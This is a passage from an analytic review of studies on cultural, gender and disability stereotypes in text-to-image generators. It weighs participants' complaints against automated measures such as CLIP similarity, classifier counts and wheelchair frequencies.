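A higher score means a picture is more like the others. Going by these ranges, the two sets that participants called repetitive were, if anything, slightly more varied than the pictures of "a person".

Ghosh and colleagues regard all three sets as too uniform, but they had no real photographs to compare them with. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), ordinary photographs of all sorts of subjects already had an average similarity of about 0.3, so zero isn't a sensible baseline. Fifty real portraits of women facing the camera would surely score higher, perhaps as high as the generated ones.

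Levi and Gilboa made this kind of comparison by giving two older image generators the captions of real photographs. Both generators produced pictures that were less varied than the photographs. For the Venezuelan set, an auditor could collect 50 real front-facing photographs of Venezuelan women and score them with the same version of CLIP.

The 2023 study doesn't fill the gap. Ghosh and Caliskan reported that similarity scores within a set varied less for "a person from Bangladesh" or "a person from Egypt" than for "a person from the USA", and took this as a sign of a narrower depiction. But low variation only means the pairs are about equally similar, whether their scores are all near 0.9 or all near 0.4.

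The Venezuelan woman may still be right about the noses. CLIP's embedding represents the whole picture, so fifty women with the same nose but different hair, clothes and backgrounds could easily get a low score. Comparing cropped faces would be a better test of what she noticed.

### "Women-lite"

All three nonbinary participants, from India, Britain and Australia, were unhappy with the pictures of "a person of nonbinary gender". The British participant called the people in them "women-lite". The Australian saw feminine faces with masculine features added.

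Ghosh and colleagues then compared the pictures with those of women and men. Similarity was between 0.64 and 0.78 for women and between 0.38 and 0.46 for men. This is the best use of a score in the study, because the participants supplied the hypothesis, the ranges don't overlap, and the pictures of men provide the comparison that the test of the Venezuelan pictures lacked.

The score can't establish that the pictures disparage anyone. Ghosh and colleagues base that judgement on participants' comments that the model treats nonbinary people as a variation on women and not as people in their own right. An auditor could reasonably call the same pictures stereotyping. With either label, the auditor would ask the developer for more varied faces.

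### The black squares

The women from Mexico, Egypt and Venezuela all had black squares among their pictures. The set for "a woman from Mexico" had one, and the set for "a woman from Venezuela" had eight. All three asked about the squares before they began ranking. They learned that Stable Diffusion had censored those pictures as unsafe, and that this happened for only a few prompts.

The Venezuelan woman was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task. She then objected to the pictures the filter had let through, in which some women were naked or made "sexy or flirting eyes". The Mexican woman also found the uncensored pictures sexualised.

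Because the explanation came first, nobody can tell how much of the anger was about the visible pictures. Someone who has just learned that a model censors women from her country will probably look at the remaining pictures with more suspicion. The interviewers could hardly refuse to answer a direct question, but before explaining, they could have asked what she thought the squares were and recorded her first impressions of the other 42 pictures. They could also have left the squares out of the first ranking and shown them afterwards.

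Her main observation doesn't depend on the order. The 2023 classifier had also rated pictures of Venezuelan women as far more sexualised than pictures of British women, and anyone can check whether the women in a picture are wearing clothes. Her account of the harm goes further than the classifier's score, because she objected that women in Venezuela "don't just walk around like this", so the pictures were false as well as insulting.

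### What was already known

Some of the interview findings confirm earlier work, and Ghosh and colleagues are open about this for the sexualised pictures.

| Complaint | Earlier evidence | What the interviews added |
|---|---|---|
| "A person" is usually a man | The 2023 similarity scores | A possible conflict between score and viewer, for Bangladesh |
| Latin American and Egyptian women are sexualised | The 2023 classifier scores and black squares | The women's anger, and objections to pictures that passed the filter |
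| South Asians look rural and poor | Focus groups by Qadri and colleagues | An Indian man's view that a rural majority is fair but a total absence of city people isn't |
| Nonbinary people look like altered women | Not tested in the 2023 study | A new finding, which the scores then supported |
| Chinese people wear masks; Egypt looks ancient | Not tested in the 2023 study | New findings, without a count |

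The interviews agree with the 2023 study but don't independently replicate it, because two of the three authors worked on both studies, which used the same prompts and the same version of the model. The agreement does show that users notice and mind what the scores detected, which the scores alone couldn't establish.

It's hard to tell how many interviewees shared each complaint, because the paper lists codes for satisfaction, dissatisfaction and anger but doesn't give the number of people each code applied to. The results include 13 of the 14 participants but not the American woman, so readers can't tell whether she was content with her pictures.

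### The authors' own limits

Ghosh and colleagues interviewed one or two people per country, and argue that generalising from them to whole cultures would repeat the homogenisation they criticise in the pictures. It would also put an unfair burden on participants to be perfect spokespeople, one that usually falls on marginalised groups.

They also point out that most of the interviewees were women, and that the complaints about missing women are a direct result of this. The sample affects how often such a complaint comes up, but not how many women are in the pictures, which is another reason to count the women shown.

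These findings all concern Stable Diffusion 2.1. For *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio (2026) observed ten artists using a later version, Stable Diffusion 3, and heard some of the same complaints. Prompts for an AI researcher and a café owner kept producing white people, and a prompt for a Māori woman produced some pictures with bare shoulders and very little clothing. But the researchers had asked each artist beforehand for a subject that the model was likely to misrepresent, stereotype or censor, and allowed each at most ten pictures. The sessions therefore can't show whether version 3 produces such pictures more or less often than version 2.1.

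## What participants found about culture and nationality

The 2024 interviews covered 12 countries, with only one or two people from each. Other researchers have brought together several people from the same country, which shows whether they object to the same things. Their findings also help explain why a metric misses a harm: nobody has defined a category for it, the software misreads the picture, or the harm depends on who is looking.

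### Three failures in South Asia

Qadri and colleagues held their 2023 focus groups with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. In the first session, participants discussed good and bad depictions of their cultures in the media. Three weeks later, they judged pictures that DALL-E, Imagen, Parti and Stable Diffusion had generated from the 120 prompts. The researchers grouped the complaints into three failures: the models did not recognise cultural subjects, defaulted to dominant cultures, and repeated outsiders' tropes.

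Sometimes the models didn't recognise a cultural subject at all. "Heer Ranjha" is a love story from rural Punjab, but none of the pictures included Heer, the woman. One Pakistani participant thought the man looked like a North Indian monarch. For the Baitul Mukarram mosque in Dhaka, a model drew a generic mosque with a green dome, which the real building doesn't have.

Participants accepted that there are many ways to draw a South Asian family. They expected accuracy only where a subject has a standard form, such as a landmark, a painter's style or cricket equipment. They were most annoyed that the models did better with Western subjects. In the first session they had seen recognisable imitations of Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, but the models couldn't imitate the Pakistani painter Sadequain or the Bangladeshi painter Zainul Abedin.

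Any auditor would think to ask whether the mosque is the right one, but the software could misread the picture, because it may have learned no more about the building than the image model did. A multimodal judge with photographs of the real mosque could probably catch the mistake now. A story has no single picture to compare with, but just asking "Is there a couple?" would have caught the failure with Heer Ranjha.

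Other pictures showed the right subject but with details from a dominant culture. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, and some of the children shown eating street food in Varanasi had light skin. Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh said the models used Indian culture to represent all of South Asia. They thought the clothes in pictures of a "South Asian family" looked Indian. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day" had Hindi writing, although the day honours people who died campaigning for Bengali.

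The Indian groups raised this less forcefully. They noticed defaults within India, such as North Indian dishes for "Indian food" and mostly upper-caste forms of dance. One participant, an academic and a Dalit (a member of the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy), said that pictures of Dalit life showed dirt and hardship but no songs or celebrations. Indian participants from other castes didn't bring this up. People seem to notice a default mainly when it leaves them out, so an all-Indian panel might have found nothing wrong with the "South Asian family".

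Standard classifiers lack the categories to detect when image models depict Pakistanis or Bangladeshis as Indian. FairFace, for example, has an "Indian" category but none for Pakistanis or Bangladeshis, so it also defaults to Indian. Current multimodal judges can catch obvious cases because they easily tell Hindi writing from Bengali, but telling an Indian way of wearing a sari from a Bangladeshi one is much harder.

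The remaining complaints were about tropes, outsiders' clichés about a place. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws, but one participant would have liked markets, frescoes and old woodwork. In "Political protest in Pakistan", every man wore a *shalwar kameez* (a long tunic and loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps. Participants also objected that women in pictures of Pakistan seemed to wear headscarves all the time, though they didn't mind headscarves in pictures of Eid, a religious festival.

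Whether a dusty street is insulting depends on the viewer, and a tourist might find it charming. Once a participant has pointed out details such as dusty streets and prayer caps, anyone can count them. Someone should count them in a larger set of pictures, because four per prompt are too few to show how often anything occurs.

### When a more specific prompt doesn't help

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024), in *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures*, focused on India. In late 2023 they held five focus groups of five people. They mixed regions within each group so that like-minded participants wouldn't settle for a shallow conversation. Nine of the 25 participants came from the south and only one from central India. Participants suggested prompts, and the researchers ran the most common ones on Stable Diffusion 2.1, four pictures at a time. Because the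 prompts were run live, participants could respond to a bad result by asking for something more specific.

Often it made no difference. In the pictures of a "Middle-class Indian family", every woman wore a saree, while many of the men wore Western clothes. Participants then asked for "Indian people in Western attire" and still got mostly sarees on the women. "Indian people in Suits" produced suit jackets, but almost only on men, and "Indian women in Suits" produced nothing but sarees. (In India, a woman's "suit" can also be a tunic and trousers, but neither meaning covers a saree.)

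The same thing happened when prompts named a specific place. Participants weren't much bothered when "Indian woman" produced images of villagers, because most Indians live in the countryside, but they were offended when "Indian woman from South Bombay", which names one of the richest areas in the country, produced much the same images.

Ghosh and colleagues call this exoticism, which they define as overamplifying or over-representing particular features of a culture, often in place of accurate details. It is worse than an ordinary default because it persists even when users ask for something else. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the requested suit jackets on the men but not on Indian women, so a general failure to follow instructions probably doesn't explain the result.

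These focus groups gave auditors their first category for stereotypes that persist when the prompt changes. Auditors can now test for one by requesting Western clothes and counting how many images still show sarees.

Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, used a more general measure. They paired nationalities with everyday activities, as in "Person from Libya getting groceries", and generated 25 Stable Diffusion pictures for each pair. They then calculated the cosine similarity between these pictures and ones generated for the same nationality without an activity. The similarity stays high if the clothes and setting don't change with the activity. It averaged 0.74 for 13 countries in the Global South, compared with 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia. The two groups didn't overlap.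 Colombia had the lowest score of the 13, at 0.63, while neither Britain nor Australia exceeded 0.42.

The gap is striking, but the researchers chose the countries partly because earlier work had found that models performed badly or well on them, so the averages don't describe the whole world. The score also doesn't show what stayed the same. A model that drew people in jeans for cooking, shopping and staying at home would also score high, though the images wouldn't be exotic. The measure is useful for deciding which countries to examine, but someone still has to look at the images.

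Ghosh and colleagues' direct test of persistence is more convincing. When they asked for people wearing caps, Americans appeared in baseball caps and Indigenous Americans in feathered headgear. A Muslim surgeon in India wore a religious skullcap, while the Hindu surgeon wore a surgical one. The researchers also noticed that people from Northeast India kept appearing in red. They suspected a link to traditional dress but didn't feel qualified to say, so someone from the region would need to interpret the pattern.

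### Correct details in the wrong place

The Indian focus groups also found pictures that put a detail from one culture or subculture in a context where it doesn't belong. Ghosh and colleagues call this cultural misappropriation, though the phrase usually refers to outsiders taking something from a culture.

The pictures for "Indian Breakfast" showed dishes from several regions on one plate, but participants had expected each of the four to show a different region's breakfast. All four also included what looked like fried eggs, which annoyed a participant from Gujarat, where many people are vegetarian. For "Indian dance", participants recognised the poses and costumes of Odissi, a classical dance from eastern India, but the jewellery sat above the dancers' foreheads instead of near the back of the head, where Odissi dancers traditionally wear their headpiece.

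The objection about the headpiece is easy to verify because the dance has a convention. Some complaints about sarees are weaker. Participants said that women who looked South Indian wore northern sarees, but a generated woman has no region of origin, and guessing a region from a face is unreliable even with real people. Ghosh and colleagues concede that a person may wear a saree from another region, but they reply that draping styles are regional too and that some pictures combined a southern saree with a northern drape, a mismatch that doesn't depend on the woman's face.

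Software that lists objects would probably miss the mistake in the breakfast, because every dish on the plate is Indian and only the combination is wrong. Catching it requires a rule about which things go together. If a dancer explains where the headpiece should sit, a multimodal judge can check its position. Johnson and colleagues build rubrics from this kind of community knowledge. But the judge can't apply a rule that it hasn't learned or been given.

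### Why accuracy isn't enough

Some complaints are about emphasis rather than factual error. A Bangladeshi participant in the 2023 focus groups objected to pictures of the "Bangladesh Liberation War" because the men in turbans looked like Indian soldiers. Indian troops did fight in that war, in 1971, but the pictures showed them, rather than Bangladeshis, as the main characters in the founding of Bangladesh.

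In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations"*, Qadri and colleagues studied judgements like this with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Participants wrote prompts that combined part of their identity with a local landmark or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They judged the resulting pictures individually and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers didn't define "good" or "representation" because they wanted participants to define them.

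In Ryle's example of the wink, the same movement of the eyelid can be a secret signal, a flirtation or a parody of someone else's wink, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't reveal which. Qadri and colleagues argue that pictures of a culture work in the same way, and they distinguish five things that participants judged:

| What participants judged | Example | Could software check it? |
|---|---|---|
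| Incorrectness: a thing with one real form looks wrong | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower | Yes, with reference photographs |
| Missingness: expected things are absent | No beaches or railway stations in pictures of Sri Lanka | Yes, if someone lists what to expect |
| Specificity: the details belong to this community | Arab-style dresses and hijabs in a picture of Pakistan | Partly, with rules from people who know the difference |
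| Coherence: the parts fit together, and fit local customs and the period | People boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship | Partly, but many of the rules are unwritten |
| Connotation: what the picture suggests about people | Pakistani men who all have beards | It can count beards, but what they suggest depends on the viewer |

Accuracy is a good test for the first row of the table but hardly applies to the last, because an image of a Pakistani man with a beard isn't an error, and neither is one of a woman in traditional dress.

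The researchers also argue that people from the same culture want different things, so no single picture can serve as the correct one for comparison. In Pakistan, participants debated whether pictures of their cities should look spotless. One said an ambassador would want that, but that they would rather keep the stray cats and electricity poles. Another defended pictures of women in traditional dress as typical of the culture, and a third replied that one picture in four could show a more modern woman. In India, a participant from Kashmir said that adding hijabs for the sake of diversity would only show the local majority again, and wanted to see Muslims without hijabs and women of other religions. All of these pictures would be accurate, so accuracy isn't enough to choose between them.

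Qadri and colleagues would still use thin measures for things like landmarks, and they cite the anthropologist John Jackson, who values thin description as a factual starting point. They also admit that thick evaluation takes time and is hard to scale.

The case for counting is stronger than that concession suggests. A participant in Pakistan who said "Everyone has beards in these photos" was counting by eye across a small number of pictures. An accuracy check judges each picture separately, but a count covers the whole set, so it can show that a depiction is narrow even if every picture is accurate. The researchers' argument is therefore a good objection to using accuracy as the only standard, but a much weaker objection to counting.

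Auditors can count the beards in a set of images, but they can't determine from the count how many there should be. The two participants who disagreed about women's dress were arguing about this kind of question, and more data wouldn't have settled it. Auditors need people who know the culture to say what is worth counting and to judge whether the result is acceptable.

### Eight countries and one image generator

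The researchers behind *Back to the Communities* first planned a checklist of cultural elements that would work everywhere. In three workshops with 34 people, specialists in culture warned them against a universal test, so they developed a procedure that a group can adapt to its own culture:

1. Each evaluator writes a short statement about their age, background and culture.
2. The group agrees on themes and prompt templates, such as "Generate an image of a birthday party in [country]".
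3. Before seeing any pictures, evaluators write down what should and shouldn't appear.
4. They generate at least three pictures for each prompt.
5. They score each picture for realism, coherence, stereotypes, demeaning connotations and their own reactions.
6. They discuss the results together.

The team tried this in 2025 with their own cultures: Irish, Kazakh, Korean, Mexican, Nigerian, Pakistani, Swiss and Ugandan. For each country, a team member and about two other people judged 39 pictures, for a total of 312. All the pictures came from Gemini's web app, so the study can't show whether another model would have done better.

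Evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and demeaning connotations in about half of those. These rates don't represent everyday use, because four of the 13 prompts included the word "typical" or "traditional", which encourages clichés. Pictures generated within a short time were also unusually similar. The researchers suspect that the app was reusing earlier work, in which case an auditor would learn less from three pictures for the same prompt than from three independent ones.

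The Swiss evaluators found a stereotype in every picture but judged none of them demeaning, because the pictures matched the idealised Switzerland that the country advertises to tourists. The Ugandans judged 60% of theirs demeaning. They saw villages and poverty even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and one feared that such pictures would keep tourists away. A metric that only counted stereotypes would still rank Switzerland as the worst-treated country.

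However, a percentage based on three people is unreliable. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0 means no better than chance. The average over all questions ranged from −0.06 for Nigeria to 0.53 for Pakistan, so no group reached Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. The Ugandans scored only 0.09 on whether a picture was demeaning, so three other Ugandans could easily have produced a figure far from 60%.

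Disagreements within a national group are informative. One picture of "a person in Switzerland" included lederhosen from Bavaria, in southern Germany. Only the one German-speaking Swiss evaluator noticed, while the French speakers rated the picture as coherent. The origin of the lederhosen is a matter of fact, so an auditor should believe the evaluator who knows it. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found a picture demeaning, while two men did not. No fact settles that disagreement, so anyone training software to predict "the Nigerian view" would have to choose whose view to use.

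Emotional ratings don't fully replace the discussion either. The Irish evaluators gave fairly positive ratings to pictures of families and laughed at the pints of Guinness in them, but then complained that people must think the Irish do nothing but drink.

### What persists in newer models

Several complaints from the early studies came up again in 2025:

| Failure | Models of 2022 and 2023 | Evidence from 2025 |
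|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's culture replaces or mixes with the right one | Hindi writing for a Bangladeshi holiday | Kazakh clothes with Uzbek and Russian elements |
| A city looks poor or rural | Villagers for South Bombay | Villages for Kampala |
| Everyday clothes look like costumes | Sarees despite "Western attire" | Overly patterned or outdated clothes, according to five of the eight groups |
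| A neutral prompt gives something Western | American-looking churches for "a house of worship" | Bacon and eggs for "standard breakfast" |
| The model doesn't recognise the subject | A generic mosque for Baitul Mukarram | The wrong Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka |

The evidence about the Lotus Tower comes from workshops by Qadri and colleagues, and the rest of the last column comes from *Back to the Communities*. In 2026, Johnson and colleagues still considered it an unsolved problem that models render some cultures inappropriately. Prompt rewriting, which Urman and colleagues tested, may help clichés persist, because replacing the image model won't remove kangaroos that the rewriter keeps adding to prompts.

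This is good evidence that the same kinds of failure continue, but not that they are as frequent as before. The later studies used different prompts and asked different questions, which can greatly change the results. For example, the raters in *CulturalFrames* flagged at most 16% of any model's pictures as stereotypical, far below the figure of nearly 75% for Gemini. Its prompts described particular customs, which left fewer details for the models to fill in with clichés.

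To find out whether a current model has improved, an auditor would have to repeat the old prompts. "Indian people in Western attire" would be a good first choice because recognising the failure takes no expertise. The auditor could generate 300 pictures and count the women in sarees. The mixing of neighbouring cultures is the hardest failure to track this way, since the people counting would need to be able to tell a Kazakh coat from an Uzbek one.

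## What disabled participants found, and how their findings were tested at scale

It takes expertise to tell a Kazakh coat from an Uzbek one, but almost anyone can recognise a wheelchair, and so can software. Several teams have therefore been able to check how often complaints from focus groups of disabled people hold true in hundreds or thousands of new pictures.

### What the focus groups named

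In *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack et al. (2024) report on eight focus groups they held with 25 disabled people. Participants found that text-to-image models kept producing "reductive archetypes", stock figures that each stand in for everyone with a particular disability. Many of these figures matched existing social stereotypes, and participants worried about models repeating them.

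Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, count 17 stereotypes in those findings. Some appear only across a set of pictures, such as the constant wheelchairs. The researchers sorted the ones that a single picture can show into four groups:

- pity, as when people look sad or in pain;
- extremes, such as bionic bodies and superheroes;
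- healthcare and death, including medical settings and scenes that suggest the afterlife;
- assistive devices that the model draws wrongly, that people use wrongly, or that take up the picture at the person's expense.

The last group mixes visible errors with objections to pictures that may contain no errors. A white cane that stops half a metre above the ground is a mistake anyone can see once it is pointed out. A picture that shows only a correctly drawn cane and the hand holding it may be accurate in every detail, but a blind participant may still object that the person is missing.

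Participants also suggested that models return several different people for a single prompt and display the prompt alongside each picture. The first change would at least let a user notice when all the people are in wheelchairs, but it would produce variety only if the model can depict disability in other ways.

Mack describes tensions and tradeoffs among participants' views. Disabilities that usually have no visible sign, such as chronic pain or dyslexia, are especially awkward to depict. If the picture just shows a person at a desk, viewers can't tell that the person has the condition, but adding a sign, such as a hand pressed to the forehead, gives them a stereotype of how people with it look. Two people with the same condition could reasonably want opposite pictures, and no fact would settle their disagreement.

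In the 2026 study, users choosing pictures for a flyer or a presentation wanted the subject to "look" disabled, and some would accept a stereotype to get that.

### Twenty-one people write their own prompts

Two of Mack's co-authors then ran a study that gave participants more control. For *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) recruited 21 people with varied disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs. Participants wrote and edited their own prompts on subjects they chose. The researchers objected that earlier work treated disabled people as consumers of pictures that somebody else had requested.

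One result was a set of categories for the terms that participants used. Anyone writing prompts for a large automated test can draw on these categories instead of guessing which terms to include. A researcher who puts "a person with a disability" into every prompt tests only one phrase, while a user might type a diagnosis, the name of a device or a word that a community uses for itself.

Participants also brought up harms that combine disability with race or class, which Bennett and colleagues say earlier studies had not discussed. A fixed list of prompts would miss these harms if it varied only the disability, because the model would fill in everything else and no prompt would specify, say, a Black woman with lupus waiting for a bus. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* that the pictures defaulted to white people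 and were often inaccurate or tokenistic.

The participants also described how it felt to make the pictures themselves. Someone who describes their own life in a prompt and gets an insulting picture back is in a different position from someone who judges a stranger's results.

Participants in the 2024 focus groups had already complained that they had to carefully reword their prompts to get enough variety. Bennett and colleagues later watched people try this and found it largely ineffective at improving the depiction of disability. The Indian focus groups had the same problem when they asked for Western clothes and got sarees.

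As with other live prompting, the study can't show how often any of the failures occurs or which model is worst.

### From a complaint to a rate

Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, tested the 2024 focus groups' observations on a larger scale. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 pictures for each of six prompts, which began "A person with" and ended with "a disability", "bipolar disorder", "a chronic illness", "cerebral palsy", "a limb difference" or "hearing loss". Another model, Florence-2, then captioned every picture and drew a box around each thing the caption mentioned. The frequency of a thing, such as a wheelchair, is the share of pictures in which Florence-2 found it.

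For "a person with a disability", nearly 100% of the pictures contained a wheelchair.

That is far too many by any plausible standard. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026), which introduces a disability test set called *INCLUDE-BENCH*, reports that about 28.7% of US adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. Even if everyone with a mobility impairment used a wheelchair, wheelchair users would make up only about 43% of disabled adults, and most people with a mobility impairment don't use one.

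This is a good test because participants had named the wheelchair before Abdel Magid and colleagues generated their pictures. The team therefore didn't pick it out just because it was common in their set. An audit can divide the work the same way, with people naming the category and automated counting estimating how common it is.

Florence-2 also revealed patterns that no one had set out to look for. Pictures of people with cerebral palsy mostly showed young boys. People with a chronic illness often lay in hospital beds with their faces covered, which fits the focus groups' complaints about medical settings. People with limb differences typically wore shorts, and Florence-2 often detected a "stick" in the same pictures. The researchers checked the boxes it had drawn around these objects and found things like tree branches, which they thought might be failed attempts at crutches.

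An auditor should treat such discoveries as leads, because software that returns many words will produce some striking combinations by chance. It's worth generating new pictures to see whether the sticks come back. It also took a person to suspect that a stick was meant to be a crutch. Shorts are ordinary summer clothing, so people with limb differences could say whether the shorts bother them.

### Did other models draw fewer wheelchairs?

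In *Disability Representations*, Tevissen (2024) prompted four models for "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman" and had people label the pictures. A small, fast version of Stable Diffusion XL produced 2,000 pictures per prompt, and each of the other three models produced 50 per prompt. Each cell in the table gives the figure for men first, then women.

| Model | In a wheelchair | Looks over 40 | Looks sad |
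|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 99.9% / 99.9% | 98.7% / 61.5% | 52.3% / 9.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 98% / 98% | 92% / 72% | 62% / 40% |
| Midjourney 6 | 100% / 100% | 70% / 54% | 78% / 78% |
| DALL-E 3 | 98% / 100% | 16% / 16% | 0% / 0% |

Only one of about 4,300 pictures showed a disabled person without a wheelchair, and almost all the wheelchairs were manual. The wheelchair default therefore wasn't specific to one model or one team's software.

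Tian and colleagues approached the same question with similarity scores. In July 2025 they used Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3 to generate 100 pictures each for "photo of a person with a disability" and for three specific prompts, which named mobility impairment, blindness and deafness. They then averaged the CLIP similarity over all 10,000 pairings of a generic picture with a specific one:

| Model | Mobility impairment | Blind | Deaf |
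|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.901 | 0.808 | 0.823 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.844 | 0.800 | 0.794 |

The lean towards a group is the similarity to that group minus the average similarity to the other two. For mobility impairment, it is 0.901 − (0.808 + 0.823) / 2 = 0.086 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.047 for DALL-E 3. Both models therefore lean towards mobility impairment when the prompt doesn't specify a disability.

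Tian and colleagues read the smaller gap as a sign that DALL-E 3 is more balanced, but I doubt it. CLIP embeddings also reflect backgrounds and lighting, and DALL-E 3 placed people in a wider range of settings. A model that put every person in a wheelchair but varied the scenery would also get a smaller gap. Tevissen's labels suggest that DALL-E 3 comes close to this, since it drew wheelchairs in 99 of 100 pictures. The two studies differ in prompts and dates, but counting the wheelchairs in the 2025 pictures would answer the question.

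*INCLUDE-BENCH* covers more recent models. Lichtenberg and colleagues wrote 352 prompts and generated 20 pictures per prompt with each of 17 models, for a total of 119,680 pictures. The models range from the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana. Seven sets of prompts each use one label ("disabled", "impaired", "mobility impaired", "blind", "deaf", "deafblind" or "mute"), and an eighth set has no label, for comparison. Most prompts also specify a place, an activity, or the person's age, gender or race, as in "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book".

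Lichtenberg and colleagues cropped each picture to its largest person and used software to sort the crops into ten clusters by appearance. In two clusters, "wheelchair" was among the most common words in automatic captions. They conclude that all 17 models mainly produced images with wheelchairs when prompted for disabled or mobility-impaired people. They don't report how often wheelchairs appeared, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

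Each label accounts for an eighth of the prompts, so it produced 12.5% of the pictures. The two wheelchair clusters hold 12.1% and 10.4% of all pictures. "Disabled" prompts produced 43% of the first cluster and 38% of the second. The share of "disabled" pictures that landed in a wheelchair cluster is therefore:

(0.121 × 0.43 + 0.104 × 0.38) / 0.125 ≈ 0.73

The same sum gives about 81% for "mobility impaired" and 15% for "impaired". These figures are approximate because a wheelchair cluster may include some pictures without a wheelchair, and other clusters may include some with one.

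The 73% estimate from *INCLUDE-BENCH* shows that the wheelchair remains the usual picture even when the prompt supplies a place or an activity. It doesn't show that wheelchairs have become less common since earlier studies found them nearly 100% of the time. Those studies used bare prompts, but only one in 44 of the *INCLUDE-BENCH* prompts for each label is bare, and some of the others, such as a request for a disabled person walking, strongly discourage a wheelchair. The estimate also pools old and new models, so the newest ones could be much better or no better.

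The difference between the pictures produced by "disabled" and "impaired" supports Bennett and colleagues' interest in vocabulary. An auditor who used "impaired" might have concluded that the participants were exaggerating. But switching to "impaired" doesn't solve the problem, because the largest share of its pictures, about a fifth, fell into a cluster of elderly people, mostly men, with neutral expressions.

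The results on age and race also support what participants noticed. According to Tian and colleagues, focus group members in 2024 had seen a lack of variety in age, gender and race. In *INCLUDE-BENCH*, older white women appeared 11.4 times as often for "disabled" as for prompts with no disability, and older white men 7.5 times as often. Older Asian men appeared 3.1 times as often, while young white women appeared less than a third as often. Software assigned these ages and races, so the exact ratios may be inexact, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference.

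Relying on CLIPScore would have hidden these problems. When Lichtenberg and colleagues scored pictures against text that mentioned a disability, the two wheelchair clusters had the highest average scores, even though they were the least varied. CLIPScore also gave high scores to stereotyped pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia.

### Sadness depends on the model

The complaint about sad faces applied less consistently across models. Annotators in Tevissen's study labelled 78% of Midjourney's pictures as sad, but none of the 99 DALL-E 3 pictures they could judge. The formula for absences gives a true share of about 3% or less for DALL-E 3.

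DALL-E 3 instead often drew the disabled person as exaggeratedly strong. Tevissen suspects that hidden additions to the prompt cause the cheerful pictures, and asks whether replacing one bias with another is a solution. The focus groups had already identified this bias, since the extreme portrayals they complained about included heroic figures. An auditor who had read all their complaints would have known to check for exaggerated strength, whereas one who tracked only sadness would have recorded an improvement.

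In audits of pictures of mental illness, the result can depend heavily on the tool used to judge the pictures. Tian and colleagues had each model they tested generate 300 pictures of people with depression, bipolar disorder or an anxiety disorder. They used BLIP, an older model that answers questions about pictures, to describe the overall mood of each picture, and a second program to class each answer as positive, neutral or negative. By this measure, 99% of the Stable Diffusion XL pictures and 88% of the DALL-E 3 pictures were negative.

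Three crowdworkers ranked the models the other way round. They compared 31 pairs of pictures, one from each model, and in 24 pairs most of the workers found the DALL-E 3 picture more negative. They agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.27), but if the models were equal, a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 7 would occur about 0.3% of the time.

The reason seems to be that the crowdworkers responded to the whole scene, and in the sample pictures DALL-E 3 often drew people alone in dark or muted surroundings. When BLIP answered a question about the person's own emotion, the result was neutral for more than 90% of both models' pictures.

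Tian and colleagues also suggest that DALL-E 3's stronger safeguards widened the gap between mental illness and physical or sensory disability. Their own figures point the other way:

| Measure | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative mood, mental illness (BLIP) | 99.3% | 88.0% |
| Negative mood, physical or sensory disability (BLIP) | 34.3% | 62.7% |
| Crowdworkers chose mental illness as more negative | 95.8% | 85.4% |

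The gap is smaller for DALL-E 3 on both measures, although the difference in the crowdworkers' choices could be due to chance. Comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of safeguards, because the models differ in many other ways.

The experiment shows that both models make mental illness look much gloomier than blindness or deafness. It can't settle whether that is a stereotype, because the crowdworkers weren't disabled. A person with depression might find the dark room truthful, or might be sick of seeing it.

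### Devices, invisible disabilities and pity

None of these automated studies measured errors in assistive devices, which participants had complained about from the start. If an object detector labels something "wheelchair", the model gets full credit even if the wheels could not turn. Tian and colleagues list checking devices as future work, and Johnson and colleagues attempted it for guide canes with a rubric. People can do this task: in Mack and colleagues' 2026 study, two researchers coded pictures for the four groups of stereotypes and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 on devices.

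The large studies mostly leave out disabilities without a visible sign. Tian and colleagues excluded them from the similarity test because they lack clear visual cues, and Lichtenberg and colleagues excluded cognitive and intellectual disabilities for much the same reason. Yet cognitive disability is the most common kind among American adults, at 13.8%, according to *INCLUDE-BENCH*. These exclusions make counting easier, but they repeat part of what participants complained about by treating disability as only what is visible.

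The two coders in the 2026 study agreed well about pity, an in-between case, with a kappa of 0.75. Their lowest kappa was 0.37, for healthcare and death, even though they agreed on 90% of the pictures. Those two numbers imply a chance agreement of about 84%, which is what you'd get if each coder applied the label to about 9% of the pictures. Kappa can be low for rare labels even when coders agree on most pictures, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that the coders were confused.

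But the coders were looking for signs of pity, such as a face that looks sad or in pain, and a picture can convey pity without them. For example, it could show a wheelchair user smiling gratefully while four colleagues help her with a door she could open herself. The team coded the pictures to choose material for an experiment on helping users notice stereotypes, so the kappa shows that two people can recognise the signs, not how often models produce them.

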